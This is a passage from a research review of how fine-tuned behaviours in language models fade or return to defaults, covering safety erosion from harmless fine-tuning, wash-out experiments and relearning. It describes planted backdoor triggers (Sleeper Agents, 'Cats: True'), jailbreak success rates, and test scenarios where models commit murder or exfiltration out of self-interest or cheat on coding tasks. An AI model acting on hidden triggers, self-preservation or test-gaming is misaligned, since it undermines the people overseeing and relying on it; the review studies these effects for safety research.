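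In a control experiment, Huang and colleagues replaced the unsafe answers of the reverse stage with ordinary instruction data. Safety still declined, and it declined faster in the models with narrower training. This is better evidence of reversion than the unsafe-answer experiments, because the models were not being trained to give unsafe answers.

But the ordinary data came from Alpaca, the dataset used to train the baseline models. Training on it again could restore the baseline behaviour by teaching it again, even if the models had no tendency to return to it. Instruction data from a source the models had not been trained on would have been a more neutral control.

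### Answer length can imitate a snap back

Opposing datasets can also differ in ways unrelated to the behaviour, as Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found in *An Emergent Mirage*. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a post-trained assistant, on harmful financial advice, then sound advice, then harmful advice again, and also ran the reverse order. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. The dataset had 6,000 pairs of answers, one sound and one harmful for each question. At regular intervals, the model answered eight harmless questions 50 times each, and another model judged the answers.

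At first the results looked like a return to the default. Training on bad advice made misaligned answers much more common, and training on just 40 examples of good advice then made them much less common. The model stayed aligned through a second round of bad advice.

The researchers then noticed that the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When they matched the lengths, two of the main findings changed. The rapid realignment largely disappeared, and a second round of bad advice could now misalign the model again. Longer answers give a model more tokens to learn from and may also affect how a judge scores its replies. The experiment does not separate these explanations, and it used only one model.

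The same doubt applies to the safety experiments of Huang and colleagues. Their safe answers came from a recent language model and their unsafe ones from an older public dataset, so the two sets differ in authorship and style, and perhaps in length. The researchers first tried the older dataset's own safe answers, but the base models learned these poorly and inconsistently, which they attributed to the answers' uneven style and quality. The form of the answers evidently affects how fast a model learns a behaviour, so it probably also affects how fast opposing data remove it.

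### Harmless examples that clash with the model's habits

Training data can conflict with a model's habits without conflicting with its values. Bach and colleagues audited 10,000 harmless instructions and showed how the examples with large gradients, which weakened safety the most, differ from the rest.

| Group of examples | Mean gradient size | Mean loss per token | Mean answer length in tokens |
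|---|---|---|---|
| Small gradients | 1.35 | 1.67 | 201.7 |
| Medium gradients | 3.89 | 2.33 | 54.6 |
| Large gradients | 16.77 | 5.23 | 11.5 |

Many of the large-gradient examples are classification tasks or questions about a supplied passage. Their short answers conflict strongly with the assistant's post-training, even though the content is harmless.

Bach and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B on different selections of examples and found the same pattern as in Qwen-2.5-7B. Attacks succeeded 3.2% of the time before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning raised this to 15.1% with large-gradient examples, 9.8% with a random selection and 4.9% with examples near the median.

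Bach and colleagues interpret this as reversion, because the large-gradient examples also left the models closer to their pretrained versions than the other selections did. The distances support a more limited claim, since LLaMA trained on those examples was still much closer to its aligned starting point (KL divergence 0.14) than to its pretrained version (0.51). Qwen-2.5-7B ended up closer to its pretrained version, yet attacks succeeded at similar rates on the two models. A model can evidently lose much of its safety while most of its output stays close to that of the aligned assistant.

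The finding can also be used to make fine-tuning safer. Bach and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B in turn on general instructions, school mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. Averaged over the four stages, attacks succeeded 36.7% of the time with standard training and 10.2% when training used only the examples in each batch with gradients near the median. Attacks succeeded least often, 8.4% of the time, when training used the examples with the smallest gradients, but this lowered average task performance by 0.8 points. Results varied widely between stages, but the methods ranked in the same order in all three model families tested.

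They also tried gradient clipping, which keeps every example but caps the size of the gradient. The best setting reduced attack success only to 31.2%, so they concluded that the choice of examples matters more than the size of the updates. This test is weaker than it seems because their optimiser, AdamW, already scales each update by the recent size of the gradients, so capping the gradients shrinks the updates much less than one would expect.

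Rao and colleagues also found that gradients were smaller when they trained on good advice than on bad, which they took as a possible sign that the model resisted misalignment. If those runs used the original, longer good answers, the link between gradients and length could explain the difference by itself. Length may also explain much of what Bach and colleagues achieved by filtering. Their method increases training time by about half. Dropping the shortest answers instead would take almost no extra time, so it would be worth testing whether that protects safety equally well.

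## Experiments that train on unrelated material

A hospital might fine-tune an assistant on medical questions, or a developer might add a round of mathematics, without considering the model's refusals or tone. This is more common than deliberately training against a behaviour they wanted. The new examples neither show the adapted behaviour nor teach its opposite. If the adapted behaviour fades anyway and the default returns, that is better evidence of a pull toward the default than training on opposites can give. The main difficulty is finding training data that really are unrelated.

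### Harmless data can weaken safety training

In 2023, Xiangyu Qi, Peter Henderson and colleagues fine-tuned two safety-trained assistants, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-Chat. They showed that an attacker could deliberately remove the safeguards, and that fine-tuning on ordinary, widely used datasets also made the models less safe. The team's own account, Stanford HAI's *Can Foundation Models Be Safe When Adversaries Can Customize Them?*, gives Alpaca as an example of such a dataset. *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning*, a 2024 policy brief by Henderson, Qi and colleagues, reports that several popular datasets led models to answer significantly more harmful requests than they did before the customer's fine-tuning.

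Almost every request in instruction datasets gets an answer, whatever the subject. A model that trains on thousands of answered requests may simply learn to answer requests, including harmful ones, so these experiments don't establish that the assistants were falling back to their pretrained state.

*DataShield* (2026) offers some support for this explanation. The researchers recorded a model's activations (the numbers a network computes as it reads) at the last token of harmful prompts, before and after harmless fine-tuning. They scored the activations along two directions, one associated with harmful prompts and one with compliant answers. Both scores rose after fine-tuning, and the model became more compliant even though it still clearly distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones. This does not rule out a return to the pretrained state, since a pretrained model may also represent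 which requests are harmful without refusing them.

In the study by Glass and colleagues, training on harmless data brought back refusals that an edit had removed, so a habit of compliance cannot explain every case either. The most recent change faded in both this study and the experiments by Qi and colleagues, where that change was the safety training rather than an edit.

### Measured safety moves in both directions

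Later surveys cover many more models. *SafeTune* (2026), which presents a software library for this kind of test, reports results for 16 combinations of model and harmless subject. Each combination used LoRA training for a single pass through the data. The average refusal rate over seven benchmarks fell in 15 of the 16 combinations, by up to 64.5 percentage points.

In *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning*, Khan, Winecoff and colleagues (2026) found less uniform results across a sample of 100 models, which included widely used medical and legal fine-tunes and controlled adaptations of open models. They scored the models on both general and domain-specific safety tests. The changes were large, and models frequently improved on some tests and got worse on others, so the choice of test could decide whether a fine-tune counted as safer. They conclude that safety tests of the original model are a poor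 guide to the safety of the fine-tuned one.

Individual medical models vary in the same way. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that UltraMedical was consistently safer than its general-purpose counterparts, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe than theirs, and the result for MedGemma depended on the model's size. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), which tests medical safety in multi-turn Japanese conversations, fine-tuning lowered the safety score of Qwen3-8B from 5.60 to 4.50 and that of Qwen3-32B from 6.40 to 4.85.

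Part of the disagreement comes from using different measures. A refusal rate can hardly rise if the training data contain no refusals and the model already refuses most harmful requests. A domain test, however, might measure the accuracy of medical advice, which medical training should improve. Public fine-tunes also differ in their training recipes. If a developer mixes safety examples into the medical data, the result is weak evidence of what unrelated data do.

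These surveys were not designed to detect reversion to the pretrained state, which would require giving the pretrained model the same tests. If the pretrained model scored lower on one test and higher on another than the model did before fine-tuning, then a fall on the first and a rise on the second after fine-tuning could both be movement toward the pretrained state. If scores moved away from the pretrained model's as often as toward them, drift would be the better description.

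Small differences in safety results between fine-tuned models may mean nothing. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found that safety results varied surprisingly with seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up. Results also vary with language. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* covers Llama, Qwen and Gemma models fine-tuned on harmless data in nine languages. The rate at which they complied with adversarial requests rose as much as fourfold in some settings, depending on both the training and test languages, and general capability scores did not predict the increase.

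### Manner changes more than knowledge

Default behaviour covers more than safety. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned seven assistants, with 4 to 80 billion weights, on legal or medical data mixed with general examples. They compared each one with the version its developer had released, tracking what it could do, how reliably it followed instructions, and default behaviours such as answer length, hedging, formatting and willingness to answer.

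Much of the change did not show up on the usual benchmarks. After legal training, Qwen 3 Next 80B scored 0.4% higher on a test of broad knowledge and 0.7% higher on instruction following, but its robustness across languages fell by 16.4%. Across the models, default behaviours and robustness shifted markedly. SFT caused more drift than direct preference optimisation (DPO). When DPO followed SFT, it moved models partway back toward where they had started, even though it covered much the same subjects, perhaps because the general preference data resembled what the original developers had used. Thede and colleagues found no consistent effect of model size.

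Models retain knowledge from pretraining better. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) compared nearly 30 models with the checkpoints they were trained from. It counted the questions that a model answered correctly before a training stage and wrongly after it, then subtracted the number expected from lucky guesses. Most widely used kinds of post-training caused low to moderate forgetting, with larger losses on questions about culture. Some of those losses may not be forgetting, because a model can fail to produce an answer that is still stored in its weights.

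So further training can change a model's manner a good deal while leaving most of its knowledge intact. That fits the idea that manner is a shallow addition, but the model also learned its manner last, after pretraining on trillions of tokens had supplied the knowledge, which could also explain the difference.

### Washing out a trained outlook

A cleaner test is to install a known behaviour, train the model on something else and check the behaviour at intervals. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), de la Fuente and Conmy did this with two models released by Li, Wichers and colleagues. *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), by the latter team, proposed a way to make alignment training generalise better. A model first trains on synthetic documents that discuss its "model spec", a description of how it should behave, and only then on examples of the behaviour.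 Li, Wichers and colleagues found that two models fine-tuned on identical examples could end up with different values if the earlier documents had discussed different specs.

The spec was a philosophy of impermanence, which should make a model less attached to its own survival and goals. Both released models started from Qwen3-32B. One was trained only with SFT, on reasoning and answers in which Anthropic's Claude Opus applied the philosophy to a range of prompts. The other was trained on the midtraining documents first. Qwen's developer never released a base version of this model, so the team had to add these stages to the finished assistant. "Midtraining" here therefore comes later than the name suggests.

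De la Fuente and Conmy measured the behaviour by placing the models in invented scenarios that tempt an AI agent to misbehave out of self-interest. Some scenarios involved murder and others exfiltration (covertly sending material out), and the score is the average of the two misconduct rates. The default score, from unmodified Qwen3-32B, was roughly 40 to 46%, depending on the session. A lower score means a stronger installed behaviour.

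They then gave both models the same "wash", a further round of SFT on generic instructions unrelated to the philosophy. Both models' misconduct rates rose toward that of untouched Qwen. At its worst checkpoint, the model with SFT alone had lost 88% of the installed change, and the midtrained model had lost 39%.

Both curves come from a single training run, and de la Fuente and Conmy treat them as better evidence of the direction of the change than of its size. Taking the worst of several checkpoints also makes losses look larger, because random error will push the measured rate above the true rate at some checkpoints. The results are also sensitive to how they are measured. An earlier automatic grader counted about twice as many murders as the final one, and in one comparison a gap of 0.083 between two models shrank to 0.002 when the researchers tested both in the same session.

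The two models already differed before the wash. In a separate evaluation, the midtrained model misbehaved less (4.3% against 12.3%) and scored higher on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions (56.6% against 46.0%; the original Qwen scored about 70%). The model with SFT alone had more lost ability to recover, so the wash may have changed its weights more, which could explain some of its greater loss. The midtrained model had also received more training on the philosophy in total. Comparing it with a model given extra SFT instead of the documents would show whether the kind or amount of training made the difference.

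### Who wrote the harmless answers?

De la Fuente and Conmy write that "the student", the model in training, answered the wash prompts itself. "The student" could mean Qwen3-32B before this fine-tuning or the model that had already learned the philosophy, and the two readings lead to very different conclusions. In their appendix, they say that Qwen before fine-tuning wrote a related set of answers, to Alpaca-style prompts, using its own long reasoning. For the wash data, they list the prompts but don't say which version of the model answered them.

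If the original Qwen wrote the answers, training on them taught the model Qwen's default behaviour directly. None of the examples mentioned impermanence or misconduct, but each showed how the original Qwen reasons and writes. A model that learns to imitate enough of them may also return to the original's behaviour in other situations. The return to Qwen's level of misconduct would then be due more to the data than to any tendency in the model to revert to its default.

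Huang and colleagues' equations imply that the adapted model would have had little to learn from the training answers if it had written them itself. But training on them raised both GPQA scores and misconduct, which is much easier to explain if the answers came from the original model, before it was adapted.

One remedy would be to have an unrelated third model write the answers. If the misconduct rate still settled near Qwen's original rate, and not near the third model's, the data could not have caused it to settle there.

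### The same examples, earlier or later

The timing of harmless training matters a great deal. SFT on Claude's answers had greatly reduced Qwen's accuracy on GPQA, partly because the model often failed to give a final answer. To prevent this, de la Fuente and Conmy used "replay", adding examples of the model's earlier behaviour to the new training data. They shuffled 2,956 generic prompts with answers from the original Qwen into 9,963 philosophy examples, so that replay made up about 23% of the data. They compared the resulting model with one that had received the replay only after the philosophy training.

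| Further training of Qwen3-32B | GPQA accuracy | Misconduct rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.40–0.46 |
| Philosophy examples only | 0.48 | 0.02–0.03 |
| Philosophy first, replay afterwards | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Philosophy and replay mixed from the start | 0.69 | 0.04 |

Both schedules restored the model's accuracy, but only mixing kept the installed behaviour. With replay afterwards, the retained fraction was between zero and about 0.1, depending on which session supplies the default score. The behaviour was therefore compatible with Qwen's full ability and with training on Qwen's own answers, but a period of training on those answers alone erased it.

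The result from mixing held over three seeds. The late-replay model came from a separate earlier run, so the size of the contrast is uncertain. The appendix also gives two different murder rates for that model, 0.48 and 0.353, but both are far above the 0.054 that mixing produced.

The contrast has a straightforward explanation. When both kinds of example appear throughout training, the weights have to suit both, and any step that damages the philosophy raises the loss on the next batch of philosophy examples. Once those examples stop, nothing corrects the damage. The size-weighted average of Ji and colleagues leaves out this effect of order.

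Who wrote the replay answers also affected ability. When Anthropic's Claude Sonnet answered the same replay prompts, and its answers went into the mixture from the start, GPQA accuracy stayed at 38.9%, compared with 71.7% for Qwen's answers. Misconduct stayed near zero in both cases. Replay therefore repaired the model by bringing back Qwen's own way of reasoning, and generic examples from elsewhere did not have the same effect. This was a single run, and another outside writer might do better than Sonnet.

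Some smaller comparisons suggest how to make a behaviour last. Training on unrelated material weakened the philosophy more when it updated the same LoRA weights used to instil the philosophy than when it updated new LoRA weights or the whole network. The choice of generic prompts used while instilling the philosophy also affected how well it lasted. Most of these curves come from one run each, and the full-network training on unrelated material used a learning rate ten times lower, so the results are more suggestions for further tests than recommendations.

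### Planted behaviours and pirate talk

For a time, the best-known evidence on unrelated training suggested that fine-tuned behaviours persist. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave in certain ways only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. One model answered normally unless the prompt contained a particular marker, in which case it repeated a hostile phrase. The behaviours survived later safety training, and seemed most persistent in larger models and in models that had learned to reason about their hidden goal.

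A trigger partly protects a planted behaviour, because later training that never includes the trigger does not directly train the model to respond to it differently. In Huang and colleagues' terms, the kernel between ordinary and triggered prompts might be weak. The persistence of the planted behaviour in *Sleeper Agents* was therefore compatible with the idea that training changes behaviour mainly on prompts similar to those in the training data.

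Attempts to build on that work gave less stable results. In May 2026, researchers who had made many such models, including replications of *Sleeper Agents*, reported that a treatment as crude as training the model to talk like a pirate often removed the planted behaviour. They trained on Alpaca prompts, without any triggers, and answers from a different model told to write in pirate style. Because the answers came from neither the model with the planted behaviour nor its earlier version, this treatment avoids the main ambiguity in the wash-out experiment.

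The study was a game in which one side planted a behaviour in a model and the other tried to remove it by training that did not target it. The game used 15 behaviours, most of them in Llama-3.1-8B. For example, a marker made the model answer in Spanish, and the line "Cats: True" made it mention cats in every response. The main score was how often the behaviour still appeared when the trigger was present.

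The second side could win simply by breaking the model, since a network with all its weights at zero never speaks Spanish. The researchers therefore also measured performance on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and traced how much of the behaviour each treatment could remove for a given loss of mathematical ability. If a completely broken model answered a random 10% of prompts in place of the original, mathematical performance and the planted behaviour would both fall by 10%. Training has removed the behaviour selectively only if the behaviour falls by a larger proportion than mathematical performance.

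By this standard, even the sturdiest planted behaviours were somewhat fragile. They had weakened by about 25% on average by the time mathematics performance had fallen by 10%, two and a half times as much as general damage alone would cause. Still, about three quarters of the behaviour survived a treatment strong enough to do noticeable harm, which is far from a sudden return to the default.

How the researchers planted a behaviour made a large difference to how durable it was. Training all of a model's weights gave more durable results than LoRA, though LoRA came closer to full training as the number of added weights grew. Behaviours were least durable when planting and removal used the same LoRA weights, as de la Fuente and Conmy also found for their wash. The two studies differ, however, on how LoRA compares with full training. In the philosophy experiments, behaviours planted by either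 method survived a matched wash about equally well. Those runs used one behaviour and a much larger model, so either the type of behaviour or the model's size could explain the difference.

Behaviours that existed only in a system prompt were even weaker. When the prompt was present throughout the pirate training, the model stopped obeying it but lost little of its ability in mathematics. The researchers suspect that the model learned to ignore the prompt because it never changed and never helped. When they added the prompt only at test time, the behaviour survived the pirate training. They could still remove it by training the model to answer in plain English when the user asked for pirate talk. That training teaches a model to disregard instructions, so it is unsurprising that the model stopped following the prompt too.

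Some behaviours persisted even when planted with LoRA, while others faded even after full training. The researchers found no clear rule for which would last, except that behaviours lasted longer when the trigger was an explicit request, such as "Please mention cats in your response." An ordinary assistant already does what such a request asks, so a return to the default would leave the planted behaviour in place.

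Model size had no clear effect. The researchers tested two of the behaviours in Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. At one learning rate, the larger models mostly kept the behaviour better, with exceptions, but at a higher rate the difference disappeared. In an earlier test with Llama models, the 8-billion-parameter model kept its trained behaviour better than the 70-billion one. These results don't match those of Ji and colleagues, who found that larger models lose a behaviour faster, though they trained on its opposite and not on unrelated text. Training the 15 behaviours in for longer stopped helping beyond a certain point, although it had helped in the team's earlier work with a larger model.

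The researchers also tested whether the behaviours were fragile simply because they were new. They trained Llama-8B on the answers to a large multiple-choice exam, then gave it the pirate training, and it forgot very little of what it had learned from the exam. Later training therefore does not always erase recent learning, and the gap between knowledge and manner in the earlier surveys is probably not only due to how recently each was learned. However, memorised answers may need only small changes to the weights, which could make them easier to preserve than a way of behaving.

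These experiments cannot show whether the model reverted to its old behaviour or drifted to something new. A test that counts Spanish answers gives the same score whether the trigger now produces the old plain English (reversion) or the new pirate English (drift). Comparing the triggered answers with those of the original assistant, and with those of an assistant that had only the pirate training, would distinguish the two.

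### Midtraining before reinforcement learning

If models tend to return to what they learned early, developers could try to teach good conduct early. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), by Tice and colleagues, makes this argument, citing the elasticity account. They trained models on synthetic documents about AI systems that behave well or badly, and found that the models' conduct tended to resemble the behaviour the documents described.

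OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested how well such an effect survives the training that produces a reasoning model. The researchers started with a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. They trained one copy on 230,000 documents, about 340 million tokens, in which AI systems chose the aligned action. They trained a second copy on the same number of documents in which AI systems chose the misaligned action, and a third copy skipped this stage. All three then went through the same SFT and RL on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions, without any safety training.

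The third copy makes this design better than a before-and-after comparison, because it had the same later training and so shows what the model would have become without the documents. All three copies scored about the same on science and programming tests, so a difference in general ability cannot explain a difference in behaviour.

On multiple-choice questions close to the content of the documents, the copy with aligned documents still scored highest and the copy with misaligned documents lowest, although the gap was smaller than the one Tice and colleagues had found (roughly 75% against 60%). The gap was smaller again on textbook questions, which were further from the training material. OpenAI says the effects of the misaligned documents tend to disappear during reasoning post-training. That claim is stronger than these results suggest, because the three copies still scored in the expected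 order.

This order did not hold in tests that were less similar to the documents. The researchers ran seven tests of conduct in conversation, on matters such as deception, harmful advice and compliance with OpenAI's published rules. The copies trained on aligned and misaligned documents scored about the same on five tests, and each did better than the other on one of the remaining two. Both did at least as well as the copy trained on no documents, so documents about bad AI behaviour appeared to help about as much as documents about good behaviour. OpenAI suggests that both sets made the subject of alignment more salient to the model. The three copies did not differ significantly on average in tests where the model acted as an agent, such as coding tasks that it could pass only by cheating.

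These results don't demonstrate wash-out, because the behaviour may never have extended to agentic tasks, in which case later training had nothing there to erase. Demonstrating a loss would require measuring the gap between the copies on the same tests just before and just after post-training. The experiment does show that the later training influenced scores on these tests more than the documents did. Scores on all but one of the conversation tests improved during RL, although its subjects were mathematics, code and reasoning. Training that looks unrelated to conduct can therefore change it, in this case mostly for the better.

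The dataset may also have been too small, as OpenAI acknowledges. Olmo 3 was pretrained on about 17,000 times as many tokens as these documents contain. If the elasticity account is right, later training should easily displace the effect of such a small dataset, even though the model was trained on it early.

Other midtraining results are mixed. The documents about impermanence partly protected Qwen's new behaviour from later SFT on generic instructions, and the model kept most of it. In Anthropic's May 2026 experiments, the benefits of training on its constitution lasted through RL. But when researchers used 3,000 synthetic documents to teach a model compassion for animals, its initial advantage over ordinary instruction tuning, 77% against 40% on their test, disappeared after SFT on 5,000 unrelated instruction examples. Qwen may have kept more of its new behaviour because it was also trained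 on direct examples of that behaviour after the documents.

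## What remains inside a model after the behaviour has gone

The experiments so far judged reversion by what a model writes. By that measure, the Qwen model that de la Fuente and Conmy trained on a philosophy of impermanence had almost fully reverted after late replay. But many different settings of a model's billions of weights would give the same answers. A model that behaves as it used to may be back in its earlier state, or it may be in a different state that produces the same behaviour. In the second case, the lost behaviour may be easy to bring back.

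### A thin layer over an old ability

In an influential early paper, *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) asked whether fine-tuning gives a model new abilities or mostly changes how it uses the ones it has.

One study used networks small enough to examine internally. During pretraining, one network had learned to count how often the letter "a" occurs in a string, with almost no practice at counting "b". The researchers then fine-tuned it to count "b", using strings in which "b" always occurred exactly once more than "a". The network could therefore solve the new task by counting "a" and adding one. It apparently did so, because it performed well only on strings where that relation held.

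Jain and colleagues call the added step a "wrapper". Deleting between 5 and 15 neurons made the network count "a" again and perform worse at the new task. A linear probe, a simple formula that predicts some quantity from a network's activations, could still recover the number of "a"s from the fine-tuned network. When the researchers retrained the network on its original task, it regained full accuracy in about 3,000 steps, while a comparison network that had first learned to count "b" needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate.

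The task made this result likely because adding one solved it completely, so the network didn't need to change any further to fit the data. In some settings, though, a higher learning rate disturbed the original computation.

The wrapper idea would explain why a default returns so easily, since later training would only have to remove a thin wrapper. But later training could also leave the wrapper in place and add something that cancels it. For example, a network that has learned to count occurrences of "a" and add one could later learn to subtract one from the result. It would give its original answers again, although the changes from the first round of fine-tuning would still be in the network.

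### The edit stays but its effect goes

To find out which of these happens in a language model, one has to know exactly what the first change did to the weights. Glass and colleagues knew this because they edited the weights themselves instead of training the model. To find the direction for brevity in the model's activations, they ran the same prompts with and without a request for a short answer and took the average difference between the activations. They then strengthened the weights that push activations in that direction. They tested the model on 300 questions that call for long explanations, each with an instruction to be very brief.

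Qwen3-14B answered these in 30.8 tokens on average before the edit, 17.1 after it and 26.8 after SFT on general instructions. The retained fraction is 0.29, so most of the added brevity was lost. However, the answers grew by only about ten tokens, and Glass and colleagues consider Qwen a poor test case because its answers were already so short before the edit. Among the other models, SOLAR lost all of the added brevity and the three Llama models lost none.

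The researchers then measured how far the weights had moved back toward their original strength along the edited direction. For brevity after SFT, the weights had moved back 0.04% on average and never more than 0.1%, so Qwen had lost about 70% of the edit's effect while keeping almost all of the edit. For refusal, SFT also removed much of the effect (69% on average) but only about 1% of the change in the weights. Across all 20 runs, including those with RL, the weights had moved back 0.4% on average, and models that had lost more of the behaviour had not clearly lost more of the edit (the correlation was 0.23, which could easily be chance).

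This rules out the simplest explanation, that further training undoes the edit. But the measurement was almost certain to give this result. Across the runs, fine-tuning changed the weights along the edited direction by an average of about 1.2% of their original size, so even an update that directly opposed a large edit could have reversed only a little of it. The updates were larger along the edited direction than along random ones, but they were almost perpendicular to the change that would have reversed the edit. Fine-tuning changes a great many weights slightly, and those small changes can add up to a large change in behaviour while any one part of the network looks much the same.

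Glass and colleagues gave the same SFT to unedited models, and the average refusal rate barely moved, from 90% to 94%. So the return of refusals in the edited models was a real recovery. SOLAR is an exception. Its unedited version went from 60% to 79%, while the edited version ended at 62%. The edit had lost all its effect relative to the original SOLAR, but it still seemed to be holding refusals down by 17 percentage points relative to the unedited SOLAR after SFT. No matching comparison exists for brevity after SFT, so some of Qwen's extra tokens may come from the training data's general effect on answer length.

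Glass and colleagues did not trace how the behaviour came back, but they suspect that the edited direction no longer controls it. One could test this by removing the edit from the fine-tuned model. If the later training had compensated for the edit, Qwen's answers should become longer than the original 30.8 tokens. If the direction no longer controls the behaviour, the answers should hardly change.

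### Learning the same thing twice

In 1885 the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus described what is now called the savings effect, in which people relearn forgotten material faster than they learned it the first time. Researchers can look for the same effect in models with a relearning test, in which they retrain a model on a behaviour it has lost and compare its progress with that of a model that never had the behaviour.

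Jain and colleagues ran an early test of this with small language models that write children's stories. They trained the models to stop including plot twists, then retrained them to include twists again. In one version, 12% of the model's stories had a twist at the start of retraining, the same as for a control model that had never seen any twists. After 30 steps, 56% of the retrained model's stories had a twist, compared with 31% of the control's. After 300 steps the figures were 69% and 44%, and by 3,000 steps the control had caught up. Almost all the published percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each is based on about 16 stories, so the figures are rough. In some other versions, the first round of training never really removed the twists, so those comparisons are less informative.

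Huang and colleagues applied the idea to alignment by adding a third stage to their rebound experiments. They took the reversed checkpoints whose scores matched the baseline and trained them on the original behaviour again. Scores counted as matching if they were within half a percentage point for safety and film reviews, or three points for misalignment. The longer the first stage had lasted, the faster the models relearned, although they all started from about the same score. This held for safe answers, positive and negative film reviews, and harmful advice. A model that had been trained to misbehave and then corrected could be pushed back into broad misbehaviour in a few steps, so Huang and colleagues advise against judging alignment by behaviour alone.

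A model might relearn a behaviour faster because the third stage used the same kind of text as the first, so the wording and style were already familiar. This could happen whether or not it kept any inclination to behave that way. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (Zhou, 2026) separated these possibilities for simple facts. It used 576 invented facts, such as that the element of Myrorak is zoridium. For each one, Qwen2.5-1.5B either learned the fact, saw both names equally often but never together, or learned a wrong answer to the same question. All versions then trained on about 3,000 new facts, which made the model forget much of what it had learned.

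When Zhou taught the model the correct facts again, it learned facts it had once known faster than facts about names it had only seen. Having learned a wrong answer did not speed up learning, so practice with the question does not seem to explain the result. The saving was about 0.7 of a training step, or 18% of the roughly four steps needed for a completely new fact. The advantage was largest at the start and had nearly vanished by the sixteenth step.

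The model in this experiment forgot only partially, and at the main checkpoint it still slightly favoured the answers it had once learned. Zhou achieved complete forgetting only by wrecking the model. The saving remained after statistical adjustment for the leftover knowledge, but that is weaker evidence than a comparison starting from equal behaviour would have been.

Even equal behaviour is hard to define. Zhou had planned to count two versions of a model as equivalent if the distance between their answer distributions was below 0.03. The distance never fell that low because the threshold was too strict. Even two models with the same history but different random seeds were 0.04 apart. A study that looks for a perfect return to the default could likewise mistake ordinary variation between training runs for a trace of earlier training.

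The best evidence for a case of near-total loss comes from speech recognition. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) modelled children who are adopted abroad and forget their first language. They trained networks on German speech, for instance, then switched abruptly to French. To measure how much German was lost, they connected the speech-processing half of the network, as it changed during French training, to the original German text-writing half. Accuracy on German fell to 25.9%, about what the writing half achieved when it received scrambled sound. Yet when retrained on German, these networks reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than networks that had heard only French. They also needed 12.8% fewer steps than networks that had started with English, so having learned some other language first does not explain the faster relearning.

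Plantinga and colleagues exchanged layers between networks to find where the advantage came from. It shrank most when they replaced the earliest layers, which process raw features of sound, with those of a network that had never been trained on German. They argue that early layers resist change because the later layers depend on them. A language model's refusals or tone may not resist change in this way, since developers add them last and little else depends on them. The internal resemblance to a German-only network peaked after about 5,000 to 6,700 updates on the first language and then declined slightly. In the experiments of Huang and colleagues, by contrast, more first-stage training always meant faster relearning.

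### Text from the first training stays more likely

A behaviour score records only whether an answer falls above or below a threshold. Huang and colleagues therefore also measured the probability Gemma-2-2B assigned to the first-stage training text after its score had returned to the baseline. The table gives the geometric mean probability per token in one of three runs, converted from the published log-probabilities.

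| Text from the first stage | No first stage | After 128 steps | After 512 steps | After 1,024 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers | 25.3% | 31.6% | 34.5% | 35.3% |
| Positive film reviews | 5.0% | 5.5% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Harmful advice | 9.8% | 12.5% | 14.6% | 11.9% |

The probability did not fall back to its starting value in any run. For safe answers and film reviews, it rose steadily with the length of the first stage. The results for harmful advice were noisier.

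Part of this difference is probably unrelated to the lost behaviour. The models in the first column went through neither the first stage nor the reverse stage. Training on negative reviews in the reverse stage also teaches a model how film reviews are written, which makes positive reviews more likely too. For film reviews, most of the rise is between the models with no first stage and those with 128 steps of it, where this effect would appear, and there is very little rise after that. The differences between 128 and 1,024 steps are better evidence of a trace, though models with a longer first stage may also have needed a longer reverse stage. A model that went through only the reverse stage would be the right comparison.

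These results count against the claim that a reversed model has fully returned to its earlier state. The difference appears in log-probability, which is closely related to the compression rate that Ji and colleagues use to measure fit in their account of elasticity. Their definition is still consistent with the results, because it requires only that the model come within some chosen distance of the original. But a retained fraction of 0 doesn't show how the model will respond to more training, which may be the more important question for a developer.

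### Reading the training topic from unrelated text

Unlike relearning tests, reading a model's activations does not change the model, and after narrow fine-tuning the activations can be surprisingly easy to interpret. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 samples of ordinary web text through models before and after fine-tuning and averaged the difference in activations on the first five tokens. They then converted that average into words, or added it to the model's activations while it answered everyday prompts.

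The difference revealed the topic of the fine-tuning even though the web text was unrelated to it. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the words included "Culinary", and a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist produced text about cake. The researchers gave this information to an AI agent and asked it to work out what each of 33 models had been trained on. With five test prompts per model, the agent identified the broad objective in 91% of cases. An agent that could only talk to the models identified it in 39% of cases, with 50 prompts per model.

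Minder and colleagues think the trace is a kind of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can lower its loss by making baking-related text more likely in every context. When they replaced the part of the activations that holds the trace with the original model's, all three models they tested got worse at predicting the fine-tuning text, and two got better at predicting ordinary text.

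Mixing in ordinary pretraining text removed most of the trace, even with only one such sample for every ten fine-tuning samples. Llama 3.2 1B then also learned the false facts less well, but two other models kept most of what they had learned, so a faint trace does not mean that the training had little effect. Broad training that turns a base model into an assistant left little or no trace, so this method may reveal much more about the narrow behaviours that researchers plant than about ordinary post-training. Nobody had tried to remove the behaviour from these 33 models, so the results do not show whether the trace would outlast the behaviour.

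### An owl preference over ten generations

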